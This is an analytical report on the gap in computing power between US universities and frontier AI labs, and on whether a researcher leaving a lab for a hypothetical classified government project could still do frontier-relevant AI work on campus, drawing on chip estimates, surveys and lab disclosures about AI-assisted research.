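# The University Compute Gap and Whether Frontier AI Researchers Could Continue Their Work in Academia

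## What is being judged, and the terms needed to judge it

The university compute gap is the difference between the computing power, or "compute", that universities can put into artificial intelligence (AI) research and the far larger amount available to frontier labs. Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest current capability. Because compute limits what a researcher can try, the gap matters to anyone considering leaving a frontier lab for a university.

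Suppose the US government moves one such lab's most advanced work into a classified national project. Anyone who wants to keep working with the newest model, its code or the records of past experiments must pass government vetting for a security clearance. One researcher at the lab, who designs training methods, refuses. A university offers that researcher a post, with students and a share of the campus computing cluster. The researcher would still have a job in science, but it is less clear whether the work would still matter to the most advanced AI or whether the researcher would in effect have left the field.

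### How near the scenario is

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early statement of the idea in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 monograph *Situational Awareness* (Fortune, 2025). That November, the congressionally chartered U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence (The Washington Times, 2024). No such project is publicly known to exist as of early December 2026.

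Aschenbrenner expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. They would work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling classified material, under heavy vetting and constant monitoring, with "reduced freedom to leave". He presents this as a forecast, though he spends most of the chapter arguing that the government ought to take charge. The limit on leaving matters because a researcher who joins and later changes their mind takes away state secrets, along with legal duties that could still apply at a university. Someone who refuses before the project starts takes away only what a company employee knows.

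Part of the forecast has come true in a looser form. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described officials dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet the labs remain private. In September, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) still described company heads as single individuals who decide to release models. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation. The president's Super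 Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

The closest real case is in cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold US clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. The account rests on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. The labs employ many foreign experts, and one source warned that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' work and then bar them from reading it. Researchers can therefore be excluded because they cannot get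 a clearance as well as because they refuse one, and either way they have the same choice of employers.

The value of a university post would also depend on the form of the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names several routes: the government could nationalise the labs, start its own project, or partner with industry. If it started its own project and left the companies alone, a researcher who refused to join could stay put or move to a competitor, and a university would be one option among several. But the same work expects a successful project to absorb friendly AI efforts and prevent unauthorised ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that a government could effectively ban outside frontier training by monopolising the chips, without nationalising any company. A researcher who left would then have few other places to go, and the university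 would have trouble getting hardware. This harder case is the better test, because a researcher who could continue under it could also continue under the milder ones.

### Chips, GPU-hours and FLOP

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets these numbers. The training program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and graphics processing units (GPUs) can do thousands of these operations at once.

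A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision usual in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a well-run job might get 40% of its peak speed. Universities generally allocate compute in GPU-hours, meaning one GPU for one hour. At 40% of peak, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

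A rule of thumb connects the size of a model to the compute needed to train it:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two come from processing the token, when the chip multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more.

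Under the rule, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹), or about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly 4,100 H100-hours, or three weeks on a single server with eight of the chips, which many university groups could manage. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times the compute, and the same server would need almost six years.

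The rule is rough. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only that fraction counts. Very long texts take extra compute. Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, also takes extra compute because the model has to generate those attempts first.

A university's offer of GPU-hours means little until the researcher knows which chips it covers and how many they can use at once. An A100, the H100's predecessor, performs about a third as many operations per hour as an H100. The number of chips matters because a model may not fit in one chip's memory. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so the 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes, and the usual H100 has 80. Using these methods, a researcher therefore could not train the model on one H100 for 4,100 hours, but could train it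 on eight linked H100s in about 510 hours.

### What the compute is for

The example above is a final training run, the computation that produces the weights a developer releases or uses. Before that run, a team trains and compares smaller models to choose the mix of text, the shape of the network and dozens of settings. The compute used for these trials is experiment compute. Fifty trials with a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 20 billion tokens, take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter run they might be used to plan.

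Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model. Each token takes about two operations per parameter because, unlike training, inference has no backward pass. A single answer takes little compute, but the total becomes large when AI agents spend hours writing and testing code for research tasks, or when a safety test repeats the same question many thousands of times. A researcher who uses a company's model over the internet pays for inference and needs no chips, but depends on the company's permission.

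For the researcher in the scenario, this division matters more than any total. Someone who invents training methods mainly needs experiment compute and may never need a final run, if results from small models carry over to large ones. Someone who tests finished models mostly needs inference, plus model access, which means what an outsider is allowed to do with a model, whether sending it prompts, inspecting its internals, or retraining it. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, allow all three. A classified project could suddenly cut off access to its own newest model without affecting the campus cluster, which would hurt the tester far more than the inventor of methods.

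### What counts as staying in the field

Being able to do research is too weak a test, because almost any computer scientist with a university post can do it. A researcher who moved there could train small models, publish papers, supervise doctoral students and win prizes without anyone who builds or governs advanced AI ever using the work. For someone deciding whether to leave a frontier lab, that would be a career in a neighbouring subject. Requiring that researchers still be able to train a frontier model would be too strict, since it would exclude a mathematician whose method every lab uses and an outside tester whose findings delay a release.

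A better test looks at what the work does to frontier AI. Work is frontier-relevant if it belongs to at least one of these kinds:

- **Building frontier models:** taking part in the training of a system at or near the highest capability of the day.
- **Supplying methods that developers adopt:** a more efficient way to train, say, or a technique for making models follow instructions safely. Citations alone do not qualify. A developer has to use the method.
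- **Scrutinising frontier models:** testing, measuring or taking apart such systems in ways that developers or governments act on.

Researchers remain in the field as long as they do at least one of the three, whatever their job title. But staying in the field doesn't always mean continuing one's own work. A specialist in very large training runs who retrains as a tester of finished models has stayed, but has given up the work they were best at, which should count as a loss.

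The distinction between the kinds also helps assess some sweeping claims about universities. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, dismisses plans for "a public cloud with a few hundred million in compute for academics" as a category error, since he thinks superintelligence will be a matter for the national security state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that academic, start-up and open-source projects are not feasible alternatives if clusters and training runs grow to tens and hundreds of billions of dollars. Both arguments are persuasive about who will build the most advanced system, and a university researcher should not expect to compete there. But neither shows that the builders will have no use for outside ideas. Aschenbrenner imagines the project's leaders agonising over ambiguous "alignment measurements", which are tests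 of whether a system does what its makers intend. Somebody has to invent these tests, and nothing in his account implies that the inventor must have a security clearance.

Secrecy makes the test harder to apply. When a frontier lab adopts an academic method today, it may mention the method in a technical report, or its staff may talk. Neither would happen with a classified project, so the inventor might never learn that the method was in use. Someone trying to scrutinize the project's system, by contrast, would know that they lacked access to it. Aschenbrenner expects open models to keep appearing a couple of years behind the leaders, and a university group could study those as stand-ins. The findings would count as frontier-relevant only to the extent that the open models behave like the classified system and someone inside the project pays attention.

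### The questions in order

The judgement then depends on six questions, whose order matters because an early answer can make a later question pointless for some kinds of work.

1. How large is the gap between universities and frontier labs, for final training runs, for experiments and for inference? A single ratio would hide the differences that decide individual cases.
2. What does the leaver lose besides chips? Colleagues, proprietary code, unpublished results and early sight of new models may be harder to replace than hardware.
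3. Which work survives on a university budget? Building, supplying methods and scrutiny each need a separate answer.
4. What compute could the leaver actually obtain beyond the campus cluster? The main candidate in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the National Science Foundation that gives researchers compute, data and models. States, foreign governments and nonprofits run others.
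5. Would the government let the work stay open? A researcher who refused a clearance in order to publish gains little if secrecy rules reach the university as well.
6. What became of people who have already made the move? Nobody has yet left a classified AI project of this kind for a campus, so the record consists of people who moved for other reasons and under easier conditions.

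## How much compute universities and companies have

At the end of 2025, each of the largest frontier labs had access to roughly a million or more high-end AI chips. A well-equipped university has about a thousand, so the gap between whole institutions is about a thousand to one. This ratio overstates how much compute a researcher would lose by moving to a university, because companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among large research staffs.

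### Chips on campus

The Kempner Institute at Harvard, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, runs one of the largest academic AI clusters in the world. According to the institute's *Kempner AI Cluster*, the cluster opened in spring 2023 with 144 A100 GPUs and gained 384 H100s that autumn. The next large addition came only in 2026, when the institute bought 424 H200s, which are essentially H100s with more memory, and 192 RTX PRO 6000s, which also suit graphics and physical simulation. The cluster now has 1,144 GPUs.

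Adding up different chips in this way can mislead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise, by that of an H100. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts an H200 as one and a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as 2.53. An A100 counts as about a third and an RTX PRO 6000 as roughly half, so the Kempner cluster comes to about 950 H100-equivalents.

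Advertised speeds are less reliable. The Kempner Institute gives its cluster's peak as 1.8 exaFLOPS, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, in 16-bit arithmetic. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, that would take 1,800 H100s, far more chips than the cluster has. The figure probably uses Nvidia's higher rating for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, a speed that ordinary training does not reach.

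Most users can have only a small part of the cluster. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that Kempner's standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. Harvard also offers faculty across its schools awards of up to 64 Kempner GPUs for up to 30 days. The largest award comes to about 46,000 GPU-hours, enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example 11 times on H100s. In John's *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (2026), the institute's executive director says that one large project can now reserve nearly 400 H200s while everyone else uses the remaining chips. She says that at most universities, such a project would stop all other work for months.

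The Harvard Crimson reported in October 2026 that Harvard was considering spending about $25 million on a university-wide cluster roughly the size of the Kempner Institute's. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, estimated that it could double Harvard's AI computing capacity. The $25 million figure is not final. Sabatini and an anonymous source had heard it in talks about a $50 million research fund, and the university declined to comment. Sabatini called demand for GPUs on campus "essentially infinite", so researchers would probably still have to wait for them even if the supply doubled.

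The University of Texas at Austin has more chips than Harvard, but it shares most of them with researchers elsewhere. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025) announced a total of more than 5,000. Over 4,000 are Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, in Horizon, a supercomputer that the National Science Foundation pays for. The university keeps just over 1,000 other GPUs for its own faculty and students. According to the *Horizon User Guide* (2026) from TACC, the Texas centre that runs the machine, Horizon opened to early users on 17 November 2026. It had not reached full production by late that month.

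Other well-known campuses have less. According to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Texas A&M bought 760 GPUs from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, for $45 million, and the University of Florida has 1,120 A100s. Florida's cluster has more chips than Texas A&M's purchase but only about half the compute.

### Chips at the frontier labs

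Frontier labs rarely publish chip counts, so outsiders estimate them. The most complete estimates are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five developers at the end of 2025. The table compares its median estimates with the campus figures.

| Organisation | H100-equivalents | Likely range or basis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | End of 2025 |
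| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | End of 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | End of 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | End of 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | End of 2025 |
| Horizon (national machine at UT Austin) | about 10,000 | over 4,000 Blackwell GPUs | Late 2026 |
| UT Austin, for its own researchers | about 1,000 or more | if the chips match an H100 | Announced 2025 |
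| Harvard, Kempner Institute | about 950 | 1,144 mixed GPUs | 2026 |
| Texas A&M | about 760 | 760 Hopper GPUs | Ordered by mid-2025 |
| University of Florida | about 370 | 1,120 A100s | Mid-2025 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its computing used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated 1.74 million chips from these figures, using the power draw of each chip type and assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

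The Anthropic figure is less certain because it starts from a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a rival, described Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI widened the range to allow for bias and checked the result against the data centres Amazon built for Anthropic. For Google and Meta, it is hard to determine which of the parent company's chips belong to the AI lab and which rank advertisements or serve cloud customers.

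On these numbers, OpenAI had about 1,800 times the compute of the Kempner cluster, and SpaceXAI about 650 times. But the lab totals include inference for the public. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which leaves some 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development, or around 900 times the Kempner cluster. The different dates make the gap look smaller, because the campus figures include 2026 purchases and the lab figures do not. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before and equal to the price of Harvard's possible new cluster every four and a half hours.

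### How fast the gap is growing

Shu and colleagues at the University of Georgia compared the growth in computing capacity at more than 50 leading US research institutions between 2020 and 2025 with growth at national facilities and in industry. They counted permanent installations with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 10¹⁴ operations per second, and excluded rented cloud time. They estimate that capacity grew by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national facilities and 78% in industry, which over five years multiplies it by about 2.3, 6 and 18 respectively. They attribute the universities' slow growth to limited capital and replacement cycles of three to five years.

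The ranking is plausible, but the exact percentages are not reliable. Shu and colleagues give neither the yearly totals nor the formula behind them. For national systems they cite a rise from 0.20 exaFLOPS in 2020 to 1.74 in 2024, which is 72% a year, but they also say speed doubled about every 18 months, which is 59% a year. Neither matches their 43%. They also mix number formats, using a 64-bit benchmark for national systems and 8-bit and 16-bit ratings for industrial examples. The same chip can perform many times more operations in 8-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, so a change of format can look like growth. The categories also overlap. Machines funded by the National Science Foundation count as national under the definitions, yet one of them, Frontera in Texas, appears as the leading university system.

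*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful source and gives higher growth rates for every group. It covers about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025 and measures all their speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. The speed of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, against 1.9 for the leading government and university machines, so the company lead widened by about 40% a year. The rates from Shu and colleagues imply that industry's lead over universities widened by about 50% a year. The two studies therefore roughly agree on how fast the gap grew, although they disagree on the underlying growth rates.

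A single campus's compute grows unevenly, which average growth rates don't show. At the end of 2023, the Kempner cluster had about 430 H100-equivalents and OpenAI had about 103,000, a ratio of 240 to one. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet had grown 17-fold but Kempner's planned expansion had not yet arrived, so the ratio was about 4,000 to one. Kempner's 2026 purchase lowered it to 1,800 to one relative to OpenAI's 2025 fleet, but the actual ratio was higher because OpenAI's fleet kept growing. Someone who joins a university just after a large purchase is unlikely to see a better ratio for several years.

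### Who owns the large machines

In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies owned less than 40% of total AI supercomputer performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

Pilz and colleagues put universities and governments in the same category, so the public share is a poor measure of how much compute universities have. The largest public machine in the dataset is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and a university researcher cannot count on using it for language models. Even El Capitan had only 22% of the speed of the largest company machine at the time, xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and hardware costing an estimated $7 billion.

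Most campus clusters are too small for the dataset, which includes only machines that had at least 1% of the speed of the leading system when they started up. By March 2025, with Colossus in the lead, the minimum was about 2,000 H100s, twice the size of the Kempner cluster today. The data also cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Companies disclose less than governments do, so the true private share is probably higher than 80%.

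OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of that compute goes to customers other than the frontier labs. Epoch AI put the combined use of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at probably under 4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world total at 17.1 million.

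A university with enough money could therefore rent time on the same kinds of machines, but renting is expensive for steady use. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) found that a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The purchase price leaves out power and staff, but a laboratory whose university covers those costs has good reason to own its chips.

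### Who produces the notable models

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed argued that elite universities had been crowding less prestigious ones out of the top AI conferences since 2012, partly because of unequal access to compute. By 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had shown that companies were carrying out the vast majority of AI training runs.

The latest figures show a wider gap. Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted from 2025, companies produced 87 (91.6%), companies and universities jointly produced five, and universities on their own produced one. OpenAI produced 19. From 2014 to 2025, Google was responsible for 191 notable models, and the most prolific universities, Tsinghua and Stanford, for 26 each.

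These numbers come from Epoch AI's hand-curated list of models that advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. For someone weighing a move, the larger problem is that the list attributes each model only to whoever trained it. If a company trains a system with a method from a university laboratory, the model counts only as industry's. A test that uncovers a flaw in someone else's model does not count either. The 91.6% figure is good evidence that a university is a poor place to build frontier models, but building them is only one of the three kinds of frontier-relevant work.

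### What researchers say they have and need

Institutional totals also don't show how much compute an ordinary laboratory gets. Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed academics over three weeks in April 2024 about the compute available to them personally or for each project. They advertised the survey by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and 50 people at 35 institutions in several countries replied. About 60% were doctoral students.

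The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Respondents with more resources could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster three out of five or lower. Some said they waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. For large models, fast links between servers matter as much as the number of chips, but 41% could not run a job across more than one server. At one American liberal arts college, the only GPUs available were four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer.

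A sample of 50 volunteers cannot give precise percentages, and people frustrated by their hardware may have been more likely to reply. The low numbers are still consistent with the campus totals, since hundreds of people may share a thousand chips and most universities have no cluster that large.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated what researchers could train with these small allocations, by timing a few training steps on various machines and extrapolating to full runs. Pythia-1B, an open research model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. With better software settings, four A100s could repeat the run in 18 days, using less than half the GPU time. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days on the same four chips. A doctoral student with four A100s could train the smaller model once or twice in a term, but could not run the dozens of trials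 needed to improve its design. Only 17% of respondents reported training models of under a billion parameters from scratch.

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger, earlier survey that seems to contradict this. AI researchers worried more about talent and data than about compute, and academics and industry researchers differed little. The team, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contacted researchers who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and industry staff found through LinkedIn data. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, nearly all between late spring and July 2022. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia and 120 in industry.

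The questions approached the subject from several sides:

- Respondents thought of the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, and rated what its success had depended on. Some 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, against 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.
- If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute.
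- Lack of data or of available researchers had led them to reject or abandon projects more often than lack of compute had, and 43% had never rejected a project for want of compute in the past two years. Yet 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.
- For their most compute-intensive project in five years, academics reported spending less money than industry researchers but using a similar number of GPU-hours.

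Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access over the previous two years, but they were not significantly more worried about the coming decade.

The survey's results conflict with the chip counts partly because of when it was done. Respondents answered months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and described projects going back to 2017. Most of the growth in labs' chip fleets came later. The highest answer option for GPU-hours was "more than 500,000", an amount that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could deliver in about 17 minutes. The survey also counted an hour on an old chip as equal to an hour on a new one, a weakness that Gelles and colleagues acknowledge.

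The survey's "industry" group was also much broader than the frontier labs. It included machine-learning engineers at any kind of company, technical staff at 46 AI start-ups, and company employees who had published at the chosen venues. Most industry respondents worked for firms with more than 500 employees, a category that includes banks as well as Google. OpenAI had only a few hundred employees in 2022, and only nine industry respondents came from companies of 101 to 500 people. The survey therefore compares academics with typical AI professionals, and it provides almost no evidence about how academics compare with the few hundred people who were then training the largest models.

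Researchers also tend to choose problems that suit the compute they have, and after a few years they may not notice the limit. One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that such areas held several lifetimes' worth of work. A researcher who has never planned a thousand-GPU experiment will not report abandoning one. Consistent with this, respondents who had used more compute in the past were more concerned about future compute, and academics who already used a great deal were the most worried.

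That last result matters most for someone leaving a frontier lab, who would arrive as a heavy user of compute with habits and questions formed on a large cluster. The finding about talent is also less reassuring for them than it looks. A university group short of skilled people gains a great deal by hiring a frontier researcher, but that researcher already has the skill and will probably be limited by compute next. The survey is more encouraging for people willing to change topic, because in 2022 most AI researchers in both sectors were doing work that they valued and that compute did not usually stop.

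### Chips per researcher

What an individual would lose depends on how many people share the chips:

chips per researcher = total chips × share used for research ÷ number of researchers

OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and half of them went to research and development. If 3,000 researchers and engineers shared that half, each had an average of 290. The Kempner cluster has 950 H100-equivalents. If all of them are used for research and shared by 200 active users, each user has an average of just under five. Under these assumptions, the average researcher or engineer at OpenAI has about 60 times as much compute as the average Kempner user.

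Both headcounts are assumptions, and the ratio depends on them. It falls to about 15 if OpenAI has 6,000 people and Kempner only 100, and rises to about 240 if OpenAI has 1,500 and Kempner 400. No reasonable headcount removes the gap, because OpenAI would need more than 180,000 researchers to bring its average down to Kempner's.

A researcher's actual access to compute can differ greatly from these averages. The research half of OpenAI's compute includes final training runs, which can occupy a large block of chips for months on behalf of the whole company, so a junior researcher there may have far fewer than 290 chips for their own ideas. At universities, a Kempner user may run 16 GPUs at once when others are idle, and a project that wins the large reservation gets nearly 400 H200s for the length of the reservation, somewhat more than the average OpenAI researcher's share.

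Large national centres can look much worse on this measure. Stanzione (2026), in *Horizon*, counted about 2,000 GPUs and more than 20,000 active users a year at the Texas centre before Horizon opened, or about one GPU for every ten users. Many of those users run simulations on CPUs and never request a GPU, so this ratio is a poor guide to what an AI researcher would get there.

The typical academic in the 2024 survey had four GPUs for a few days. If those were A100s, that is 1.3 H100-equivalents, or about 1/220 of the OpenAI average. A Kempner user with the maximum of 16 H100s has 12 times as much compute as that academic. For a researcher who can choose between universities, a university's cluster and access rules should therefore matter nearly as much as the decision to leave industry.

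## What a researcher loses on leaving a frontier lab

Most of a frontier lab's research compute goes to experiments, and only a small part goes to final training runs. Individual researchers depend on those experiments from day to day, so even a researcher who never led a final run could lose a lot of compute by leaving.

### How labs divide their compute

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. The final training runs for its released models accounted for 9.6% of that. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another) and models that were never released. The estimate is approximate because it combines reports of OpenAI's compute bill with Epoch AI's figures for what each released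 model cost to train.

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is very uncertain. All these figures are shares of spending, and final runs' share of the computation is probably somewhat higher because experiments leave chips idle more often.

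Developers of open models have measured how much compute goes to development rather than final training runs. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for OLMo 3, a family of open language models, and found that 82.2% went to development, which includes trial settings, failed runs and tests of data mixtures. For Moshi, an open speech model, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final runs took 0.9% to 15.5% of the compute, depending on the part of the model and the stage of training.

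About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users in 2025. If the rest was split as it was in 2024, final training runs took around 5% of the company's compute, and experiments and other development took 45%. The final runs' share may have been even lower. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's research compute spending would rise to about $9 billion that year, but estimated that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

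Leaving out the final runs barely changes the comparison between individuals. Setting aside a tenth of the compute for those runs lowers the average OpenAI researcher's share from 290 H100-equivalents to about 260, which is still about 55 times the average Kempner user's share.

The Moshi records also suggest that a researcher who left could still run many small tests but few large ones. About 42% of the runs used less than one GPU-day each, mostly for debugging and small adjustments. An academic with four GPUs could finish any of these within six hours. But 13% of the runs used more than a GPU-month each, and together they used 89% of the compute. Each of these would occupy the same four GPUs for at least a week.

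### Engineers, data and unpublished results

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), turning an idea into a better model requires researchers to write evaluations, build infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add what works to a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. OpenAI's research organisation includes infrastructure specialists, and some teams have held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. At a university, a professor and a few students would do most of this work themselves, and they would have no core training run to add their results to.

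A researcher who leaves also loses access to the lab's record of what it has already tried. OpenAI used around nine tenths of its research compute on something other than final runs, so knowing which ideas failed could greatly reduce the hardware an outsider needs. Denain and Wu similarly argue that competitors who know what works could reproduce a frontier result for a fraction of its original cost. Their evidence is mixed. A company that copies the leaders should use a larger share of its compute on final runs, and MiniMax did, but Z.ai's split was much like OpenAI's.

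Labs guard these results closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up research there. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

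Labs do publish some results. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan says that labs rarely share this kind of data, and calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Outsiders can now see roughly how fast the two labs improved, but they can't tell from the loss curves which changes to the data or training method were responsible.

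Data may be an even larger loss. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found hardly any public estimates of what labs spend on it. They also report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning, which relate compute to results, remain largely unpublished. They cite an argument that most progress in AI methods is really progress in data, including better-filtered text and better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. If so, researchers who design training methods would leave behind much of the data that made those methods work. They would remember a good deal, but confidentiality agreements limit how they can use that knowledge, and it would soon be out of date.

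### What AI agents add to the gap

In late March 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $14 worth of AI a day, according to Tunguz, an investor who analysed the company's published figures. By mid-August the median was above $600. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) put the median at $2,400 a day. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

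A professor who used AI as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher, at $2,400 a day, would spend $600,000 over 250 working days. The National Science Foundation's 2023 call for core computer science research capped its small grants at that amount in total, for projects of up to three years. One year of AI use would therefore take up the whole of the largest of these grants, which also have to cover students' pay and university overhead.

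OpenAI calculates these amounts at list prices, so the company's own cost is lower. A professor would pay the list price unless a company offered credits, but could instead run a weaker open-weight model on campus GPUs. The annual sum also changes very fast. At the March rate it would have been $3,500, which almost any laboratory could afford.

The benefit researchers get from this spending is harder to establish. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The rate ranged by task from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for complex code that serves models. For similar figures in its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. More than half of the successful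 tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably favour those they expect an agent to manage, so the rates may not hold for research in general.

The September report also estimated that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work in mid-August. The company added up its agents' running time, converted it into eight-hour days and compared the total with the staff's working time. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the staff's. The ratio measures only running time, so an hour an agent spends on a bad idea raises it as much as an hour of useful work.

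Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the lowest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. No category reached full autonomy, but over 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with Claude.

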